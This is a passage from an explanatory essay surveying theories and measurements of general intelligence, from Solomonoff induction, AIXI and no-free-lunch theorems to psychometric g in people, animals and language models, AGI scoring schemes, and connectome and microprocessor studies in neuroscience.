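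The use of Occam's razor is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. Legg and Hutter can correctly reply that a sum over infinitely many environments needs unequal weights to have a finite value, but this doesn't establish that the simple environments should get the large weights.

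### Why nobody can compute them

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, we could write a short program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the K of each, and prints the first whose K exceeds a million bits. This program would be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition no program of under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. We can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general we can't know that we have found the shortest, because some shorter candidates will still be running and we can't always tell whether they will ever stop.

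AIXI has the same problem, and even if someone supplied every K, working through all possible futures would take far more computing power than anyone could have. Hutter defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but this version is still impractical.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes the best-known working approximation. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones, and keeps the preference for simple models. The agent samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all. Veness and colleagues tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points, finding the gold earns 10, and listening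 loses 1 but reveals the tiger's position with 85 per cent accuracy. The agent got close to the best possible play after 25,000 cycles of experience, with about ten seconds of computing for each decision.

It did about as well on seven other problems, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a three-card version of poker, which took five million cycles. The version of Pacman it played has about 10⁶⁰ states and hides most of the maze from the player. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

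These results answered the complaint that AIXI could never lead to anything practical. But the agent succeeded partly because its models suit worlds in which the recent past predicts what comes next, and its designers forced it to make random moves while it was learning. AIXI's equation specifies neither feature. The measure of intelligence is also hard to put into practice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, observe that building a test from it "is not straightforward", since a computer can only approach the true value in the limit.

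*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, describes training ordinary neural networks on the output of programs run on universal machines, so that the networks would learn something like Solomonoff's method. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. If so, Solomonoff's theory has at least one use for people building AI, though it doesn't specify how much data or how large a network they need.

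Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. They say that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. This is reasonable for a definition, but it means that the theory omits much of what a theory of real systems has to explain, including energy and the effects of scale. The theory covers generalisation better than any alternative, and Solomonoff's limit on errors links performance to data. But given a description of a real network and a new task, it would supply only the best score that any agent could expect, and only if someone could compute it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Hutter and Legg, still describes this ideal as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence, but forecasts the route towards it mainly from trends in computing power and algorithms.

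### No free lunch

A group of theorems appears to rule out general intelligence. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) studied algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. The function has finitely many inputs and possible values, and the algorithms never test the same point twice. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every possible function counts equally, any two such algorithms have the same probability of finding any given sequence of values. Their average performance is therefore identical by any measure that depends only on the values found, even if one of them chooses its points carefully and the other chooses at random.

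Wolpert had published a similar result for learning in 1996. It showed that all learning algorithms have the same expected error rate on inputs they haven't seen, if the errors are averaged equally over every possible rule that could connect inputs to answers. For example, suppose each of three objects is labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the first two labels. Two of the eight possible sets of labels match what it has seen. The third object is labelled 0 in one and 1 in the other, so any guess will be right in one of the two cases.

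The theorems are correct, but they depend on giving every possible function equal weight. This is equivalent to assuming that each of a function's values was chosen independently at random, in which case past observations would carry no information about new cases. The real world is more regular than that. Nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels look like television static. A learner that expects edges and surfaces will do worse than its rivals on some of the static but better on photographs, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for any system that needs to see.

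The theorems establish that no learner can be better than another without assuming something about the world, whether or not its designers know it. Solomonoff assumes that simple sources are more likely. The theorems don't apply to his weights, because they are unequal, and don't show that those weights are right. A theory of general intelligence would have to identify the regularities in our world that make learning possible and explain how a brain or a network comes to use them.

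### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because designers can produce that skill by supplying training data or building in the solution. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. For each task, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising from the training to the test by the sum of the system's relevant built-in knowledge and its experience. It then averages the results over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to more valuable tasks.

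For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.8, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. On this measure, the first system scores 2 if it had 0.1 units of built-in knowledge and 0.3 of experience, while the second scores 0.5 if it had 0.5 and 1.1.

Chollet's formula bears directly on why a language model needs so many more words than a child, but it doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how to count the knowledge a child is born with. Chollet defines his quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so, like K, they can't be computed and in principle depend on the reference machine. In practice researchers use his ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. AI systems' scores on these puzzles have risen rapidly without anyone calculating the formula.

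Chollet's proposal is a definition, so it proves no theorem about minds and makes no prediction about any particular brain or network. It identifies the efficiency that a theory should explain, but does not explain it. He differs most from Legg and Hutter in rejecting universality. He thinks intelligence has meaning only relative to a range of tasks, and that this should be the human range when the comparison is with people. This avoids weighting every computable environment, but requires someone to choose the tasks.

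### The free-energy principle

In *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?* (2010), the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued that an organism must avoid surprising states to survive. For a fish, being on land is such a state. "Surprise" here means how improbable the organism's sensations are according to its internal model of the world. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy, which equals the surprise plus the error in its beliefs about what caused the sensations.

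Suppose a sensation has a probability of one in eight under the model. Its surprise is 3 bits, and if the organism's beliefs about the cause are off by 1 bit, the free energy is 4 bits. The organism can reduce this to 3 bits by correcting its beliefs. To reduce it further, the organism has to act, such as by moving somewhere that produces a sensation with a probability of one in two, which has a surprise of 1 bit. Perception and action therefore both reduce free energy.

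Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues answered that an animal whose model includes food and company would soon find such a room very surprising. This is a fair answer, but it illustrates a wider complaint that no behaviour could refute the principle, because someone can always propose a model under which the animal was avoiding surprise.

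Friston agrees that nobody can falsify the free-energy principle. In a 2018 interview he compared it to Hamilton's principle in mechanics, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Hamilton's principle makes no prediction until someone specifies the forces in a particular system. Likewise, Friston's supporters say that experiments should test particular models derived from the free-energy principle. Laboratories have been testing one such model, predictive coding, in which neurons pass on the differences between expected and actual signals.

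The defence holds for the principle as mathematics, but it makes the principle harder to count as an explanation. In physics, a few laws of force cover an enormous number of systems, and a failed prediction counts against those laws. If neuroscientists can give each animal and each task its own model, a failed prediction counts against only that model. The mathematics has also been challenged. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, 2021) gave counterexamples to a central step in an early version. Friston and his colleagues responded that later versions rest on different assumptions.

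Even if the mathematics holds, the free energy principle explains little about what makes an intelligence general. Friston has applied it to single cells as well as to people, and it contains no rule for how performance should change with more data or a larger brain. To predict an organism's score on a new task, a theorist would first have to work out the organism's model, which is most of the work of making the prediction.

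### Bennett and Goertzel

Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation and measures it by how efficiently a system adapts. He argues that intelligence can't belong to software alone, because what a program does depends on the machine that interprets it. In his view, this is why AIXI loses its optimality when the reference machine changes. He therefore describes the system and its surroundings together, as physical states that permit some behaviours and exclude others.

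In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Bennett also argues against Solomonoff's form of Occam's razor. Among the rules that give the right answers in known cases, he would choose the "weakest", the one compatible with the most possibilities. Someone who has opened a door with three brass keys might conclude that only those three work or that any brass key does. The second rule is weaker because it is compatible with more possibilities. It is also shorter, but Bennett argues that length doesn't matter, since a rule's length depends on the language it is written in.

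Bennett proves that if all the tasks in his framework are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on some. In his experiments on binary arithmetic, the weakest rules generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The experiments tested a prediction that could have failed, and most of these theories offer no such prediction. But binary arithmetic is a very small test, and the theorem holds only relative to a vocabulary for describing the world. Bennett says that the system's body and surroundings fix the vocabulary. If so, the vocabulary is a physical fact rather than an arbitrary choice, but somebody would still have to discover it for a brain or a network with billions of connections before deriving any scores from it.

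Goertzel's theory is the broadest. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* develops what he calls a patternist view, in which a mind is the collection of patterns in and around an intelligent system. A pattern in something is a description that produces it and is simpler than the thing itself. "Alternate black and white, eight by eight" is a pattern in a chessboard because it is simpler than a list of the colors of all 64 squares. In this view, learning, memory and reasoning are all ways of finding and combining patterns, and a mind also finds patterns in itself.

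Ben Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. He later adapted their measure to give more weight to the environments and goals a system is likely to meet, and to account for the computing power it uses. This makes the measure more realistic than AIXI, because a real system has to direct its limited effort at the world it is in. However, the weights now depend on facts about that world that nobody has listed.

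Goertzel also proposes that general intelligence on limited hardware requires "cognitive synergy", in which different learning methods help one another when they get stuck. For example, a logical reasoner with too many possible steps might use statistics from experience to choose among them. He has used these ideas to design software, so they contribute to design knowledge, and he has proved mathematically that several AI methods share a common form. However, he hasn't used the ideas to derive how fast a given network will learn or which tasks a given brain will find hard. Cognitive synergy could become a testable claim if someone specified how much a system's performance should drop when its parts can't help one another. A single large network that matched people on all kinds of tasks, without separate learning methods inside it, would count against the claim, provided Goertzel and his critics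 agreed beforehand on how to recognise a separate method.

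## Test scores of people, animals and machines

Psychologists have worked for more than a century on the question Kelly raises, whether intelligence is one thing or several. They give people many different tests and look at how the scores correlate. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 1, two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and at 0, someone's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other.

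### How to extract g

Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes this as one of the best-established findings in psychology, and it holds even for tests of quite different abilities. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold, and g is a way of summarising it.

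Suppose that many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and puzzle solving, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. We rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), which makes the total variance 4. Next we look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most between people. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could get any variance we liked by using larger weights. All four tests are in the same position here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is then a quarter of the total of all the entries in the 4 × 4 table of correlations, which has four 1s and twelve 0.5s:

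¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component, and 2.5 is its eigenvalue. The component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent, of the total variance, and the other three components account for 12.5 per cent each. If the tests had been uncorrelated, each of the four components would have accounted for 25 per cent.

Factor analysis in the strict sense assumes that each score is the sum of a shared factor and something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. Here every loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71, so the factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, compared with 62.5 per cent for the first component of the same scores. The first component's share also depends on the number of tests. With only two tests, a correlation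 of 0.5 would make it 75 per cent.

When all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. Such a component summarizes the positive correlations but does not explain them. It is still useful. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g predicts academic achievement, job performance, income and longevity.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g is also a feature of a population and does not measure how general any one person's abilities are. If everyone had the same abilities, their scores would not differ and there would be no g, but they would be no less intelligent. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the component that anyone can calculate, from psychological g, a real capacity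 that would cause the scores.

### Four explanations

Spearman believed in a psychological g, which he thought of as mental energy. Later psychologists proposed that it was the speed of mental processing, the efficiency of neurons, or a network in the parietal and frontal parts of the brain. On any of these accounts, people have different amounts of one capacity that every test draws on. In the example, this capacity would explain half the variance in scores on each test.

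Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require any such capacity. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his model, in which the mind has many small elements, or "bonds", and each test uses a random sample of them. Suppose there are 100 independent bonds and each test uses 50. Any two tests will share about 25 bonds, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component will account for 62.5 per cent of the variance, as before, though no bond is more general than any other.

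In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and good reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. In a simple version, each person has a natural limit for each of the four abilities, and the limits are uncorrelated. Each ability ends up at its limit plus 0.16 times the sum of the other three abilities. The final abilities again correlate at about 0.5.

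Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's idea in 2016 as process overlap theory. They think tests draw on specialised processes, such as those for words or shapes, and on executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Most tests need the executive processes, so someone who is weak in these will do badly on many tests, however good their specialised skills are. If the same executive processes accounted for half the variance in every test, the correlation between tests would again be 0.5.

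All four models fit the same table of correlations, so we cannot tell which is right by analyzing that table. This is the main reason g, although it predicts well, is an empirical regularity and not a theory of how minds work.

### Telling them apart

Other data could distinguish between the four explanations. In a sampling model like Thomson's, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that such tests appear impossible to develop, so nobody can check the prediction cleanly.

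Agreement between different sets of tests is weaker evidence for a single capacity than it looks. Krakauer cites a study in which g factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. This shows that g doesn't depend much on which tests psychologists choose, but Thomson's model implies this too. If each test used a random half of the bonds, the total scores from two sets of 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95, because both sets would use practically every bond.

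Mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will improve faster in others. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who twice took tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. This is good evidence that being better at one ability helps another improve, but it covers only two abilities and doesn't rule out that a general capacity also contributes.

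According to process overlap theory, each pair of tests shares its own mixture of executive processes, so different processes should explain different correlations between tests. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* tested this prediction using sustained attention, selective attention and decision speed. These explained what the correlations had in common but not how they differed. This counts against the theory, although other executive processes might explain the differences.

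An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. Researchers could teach one ability to randomly chosen children and measure their other abilities years later. Mutualism predicts small gains in the untaught abilities, but there should be none if the abilities all depend on a single capacity that teaching can't change.

### Other animals

Many other animals seem to have g, which they should not if it came from schooling or language. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five tasks that required different kinds of learning. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the mice's performance correlated positively across all five, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance. Researchers have found similar results in most of the bird species they have tested. Song sparrows were an exception, with two factors, possibly because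 the same birds performed inconsistently from year to year.

These percentages are within or just below the human range of 40 to 60, but with five tasks the first component would account for 20 per cent of the variance even if no two tasks correlated. If all the correlations were equal, 38 to 43 per cent would correspond to correlations of only about 0.22 to 0.29.

It is also hard to know what the animals' factor represents. A bold dog that explores more will have more chances to learn, and could do well on unrelated tasks for that reason. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs, but calls it only a statistical construct until further evidence ties it to general intelligence. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that animals' scores depend more on learning by association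 and people's more on working out rules. In that case, mice and people could have equally large general factors with different causes.

Primates of some genera do better than others across many tasks, but *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, warns that this correlation between tasks might have a different source from human g, and recommends comparing individuals within a species instead. The problem is more serious for language models, because many of them differ from one another more like separate species than like individuals of the same species.

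### Language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The average correlation in their study was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75 per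 cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Krakauer's figure is higher still, with the first component accounting for 90 per cent of the variance. He collected scores for 39 models, but this figure covers only the 19 that had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

A general factor can appear simply because the models come from different years. Among children of all ages, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Similarly, newer models do better on nearly everything. Krakauer found that release date alone explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark, but after he subtracted this trend, the first component still explained 77 per cent of the remaining variance.

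So the date doesn't explain everything, but size and training data might explain much of the rest. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) had higher general scores, with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must matter too. They prefer to call what the factor measures "achievement", since a model can learn much of what the benchmarks test from its training text. These studies don't rule out that the factor largely measures how much computing power and good data went into each model. This should be easier to test with models than with people, because a developer can train many networks that differ only in size, or only in data, and see which correlations remain.

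Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among reasoning models released from September 2024 onwards, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the second figure comes from only four models, which he grants is too few to confirm the change.

He also subtracts the general factor from the scores on his five main benchmarks and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the average would be close to −0.25 for almost any data. When five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting the general factor leaves each model with five remainders that add up to almost zero, so a positive remainder on one test has to be offset on the others.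 The pattern of individual correlations might still show something, such as a link between advanced mathematics and science.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a statistical model to the known scores, in which each AI system has a single ability and each benchmark has a difficulty. This lets Epoch compare systems that took different tests, which is useful because benchmarks go out of date quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an index of about 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has about 162. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, lists its index as 167. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, so 162 does not mean 29 per cent more intelligence than 126.

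The index works well for describing progress over years but poorly for separating systems with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, and each result has an uncertainty range about six points wide. Two systems with the same index could also have quite different strengths, because the method assumes in advance that one dimension is enough to describe the scores.

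### Ten abilities and an AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score an AI separately in ten domains of ability, each worth 10 per cent of the total. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses. It arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces their choice of domains to a list of 16 broad abilities, from which they dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

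| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so we can learn little from the scores about current systems. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked GPT-6 Astra against many other proposed tests of general intelligence. It found that the model had strong results on some and had not been directly evaluated on others, and concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

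*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) acknowledges an advantage of the ten-domain definition. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities before the argument about AI began, so a company can't pass by choosing the tests its system is good at. But although the definition covers many domains, it doesn't test whether a system can cope with new conditions within each one. The domains also come from studies of how people differ. An ability that all healthy adults have to the same degree would produce no differences in scores, so factor analysis could miss it even if no mind could work without it.

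Critics have focused on the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

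A zero seems too harsh, though. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he scored above average on IQ tests. Most people would have called him intelligent, but he could not have held most jobs. Whether a system like him counts as AGI depends on what we want to use the term for, so we can't settle it by choosing a method of averaging.

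### Can we rank intelligences?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption behind all such totals, that every intelligent being can be placed on a single line. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and they see no principled way to weight the endless goals and environments. For any scoring formula, someone could propose another that is about as plausible but gives a very different result.

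GPT-5's score, for example, would fall from 57 to about 32 if memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally. It would rise to 63 if memory storage counted for nothing.

Within a population whose abilities correlate, however, the weights hardly matter. In the example of four tests, tripling the weight of one would produce totals that correlate with the original ones at about 0.97. This is why an IQ score can reasonably summarize how people compare with one another. The weights can matter more when we compare a person with a machine, whose abilities needn't vary together in the human way. Even then, a system that did better than another at everything would rank higher under any weighting, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out all comparisons.

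They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a foolish mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't prove that it has the abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Melanie Mitchell takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She thinks we lack adequate ways of measuring machine cognition and suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. She recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Nobody could have learned from his score that he was reading unintended cues from his questioners.

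### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that researchers often disagree about the same evidence because they hold different, unstated views of what intelligence is. Realists think intelligence is one universal process that systems can approximate more or less closely. Hutter's AIXI is an example of this view. Pluralists think there are many processes, each suited to its own circumstances, with no common standard for them all. When larger networks improve on many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on particular benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the two views as ends of a continuum, with many researchers in between.

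Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well where there are no landmarks but would work badly in a forest. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's description. The realist's argument seems stronger, because a theory should provide a description that covers both cases and makes correct predictions about each. But saying that the problem is the same isn't enough without those predictions.

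Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has its own problem. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every living species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

We can't tell which of the two views is right from correlations alone. A strong general factor fits realism, but Thomson's bonds model and mutualism also produce one, without any universal process.

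### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says that even human intelligence isn't general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Computers beat him easily, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

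Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. He and Musk argue that the brain is general like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

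Neither argument succeeds. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The other argument applies to every finite system, since each can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, and most of the rest are patternless ones that nobody wants to solve. The same objection applies to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people reach a low level at chess, but they don't measure how many things people can learn. If Goldfeder and colleagues were right, it would be surprising that people can play chess at all, since our ancestors did not need to.

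The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Most people would call such a system general, and its builders would need much the same knowledge whatever they called it.

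The dispute still includes a factual disagreement about whether specialists will outperform generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at each than a system devoted to it, because learning one task can interfere with another when a network's capacity is limited. The positive correlations among language models don't settle whether this is right. Models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at programming too, but those models had very different budgets, and a larger budget can improve both. To test the claim, someone would have to give a specialist and a generalist the same computing power and compare them on the specialist's task.

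## Experiments on brains and models of the mind

Different mechanisms could produce the same test scores, so some researchers look inside the brain instead. The most literal way is to trace all of its wiring, which biologists first did for an animal in 1986.

### The worm and the fly

John White and colleagues mapped the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose usual form has 302 neurons. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices under an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one slice to the next. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Biologists call such a map of neurons and their connections a connectome.

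The map of the worm's wiring helped biologists work out particular reflexes, such as how the worm backs away from a touch on the head. But forty years later, nobody can fully derive the worm's behaviour from it. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on single neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release substances that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

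In October 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold, and the neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts to eat. They also used the simulation to predict which neurons in between were necessary, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions.

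This is impressive for a model that contains little except wiring, but the two behaviours studied, feeding and grooming, are closer to reflexes than to general intelligence. The simulation doesn't learn and can't get hungry. The map also covers only the brain, not the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Other teams have mapped that cord separately.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a simulated network of 64 types of cell from its visual system. They didn't know how strongly each type responds, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In this case they could predict a lot from the wiring, but only after supplying a hypothesis about what the circuit was for.

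### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome doesn't include how each neuron turns its inputs into an output, which depends on the proteins in its membrane. It also omits most of the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. About 30 neurons drive the movements of a crab's stomach, and biologists can make them produce different rhythms by washing different substances over them, without altering their connections.

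Circuits with very different settings can also produce similar rhythms. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the same system, keeping the wiring the same but varying the settings. Hundreds of thousands of them produced rhythms like a real animal's. Someone who measured the settings in one animal could therefore wrongly conclude that only those settings produce the rhythm.

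The human brain would be far harder to map and simulate. Ganguli estimates that it has a hundred billion neurons, about 700,000 times as many as FlyWire mapped, and a hundred trillion synapses.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

Better instruments could eventually fill many of these gaps. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would explain a system even with complete data. It tested the methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I computer and, in a near-identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already stripped the casing off a chip, photographed the silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

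Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record or destroy any transistor, and they knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then moves numbers between small stores called registers, or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic, and fetches the next instruction. Engineering students learn how these units are built from logic gates, and the gates from transistors.

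| Method | What it found | Why it didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needed | They do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few that strongly "preferred" certain brightnesses | None of the examples was directly related to brightness |
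| Comparing the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions had produced this brain-like pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity | A network of apparent influences | Some of the influences were real, but the method also got some wrong |
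| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The signals were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information |

The transistor removals best show how a correct result can mislead. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. Some of these were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have wrongly concluded that their function was specific to that game.

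### Is a chip enough like a brain?

Jonas and Kording accept that the evolution of brains was very different from a small team's design of the 6502, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They also accept that studying what each cell responds to may make more sense in a brain, where cells with similar functions are more likely to be close together. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has no random noise and only one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

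The choice of behaviours is a bigger weakness. The chip only started the games, and nobody played them. Neuroscientists usually try to design tasks that isolate one mental function. Jonas and Kording admit that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they argue that nobody can give an animal a task that uses only one function of its brain.

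Another difference is that Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, while an animal stores much of what it has learned in its own neural connections. Nobody could discover the game by studying the processor's wiring alone, but a connectome could reveal more about an animal's abilities than the wiring of a 6502 reveals about any game.

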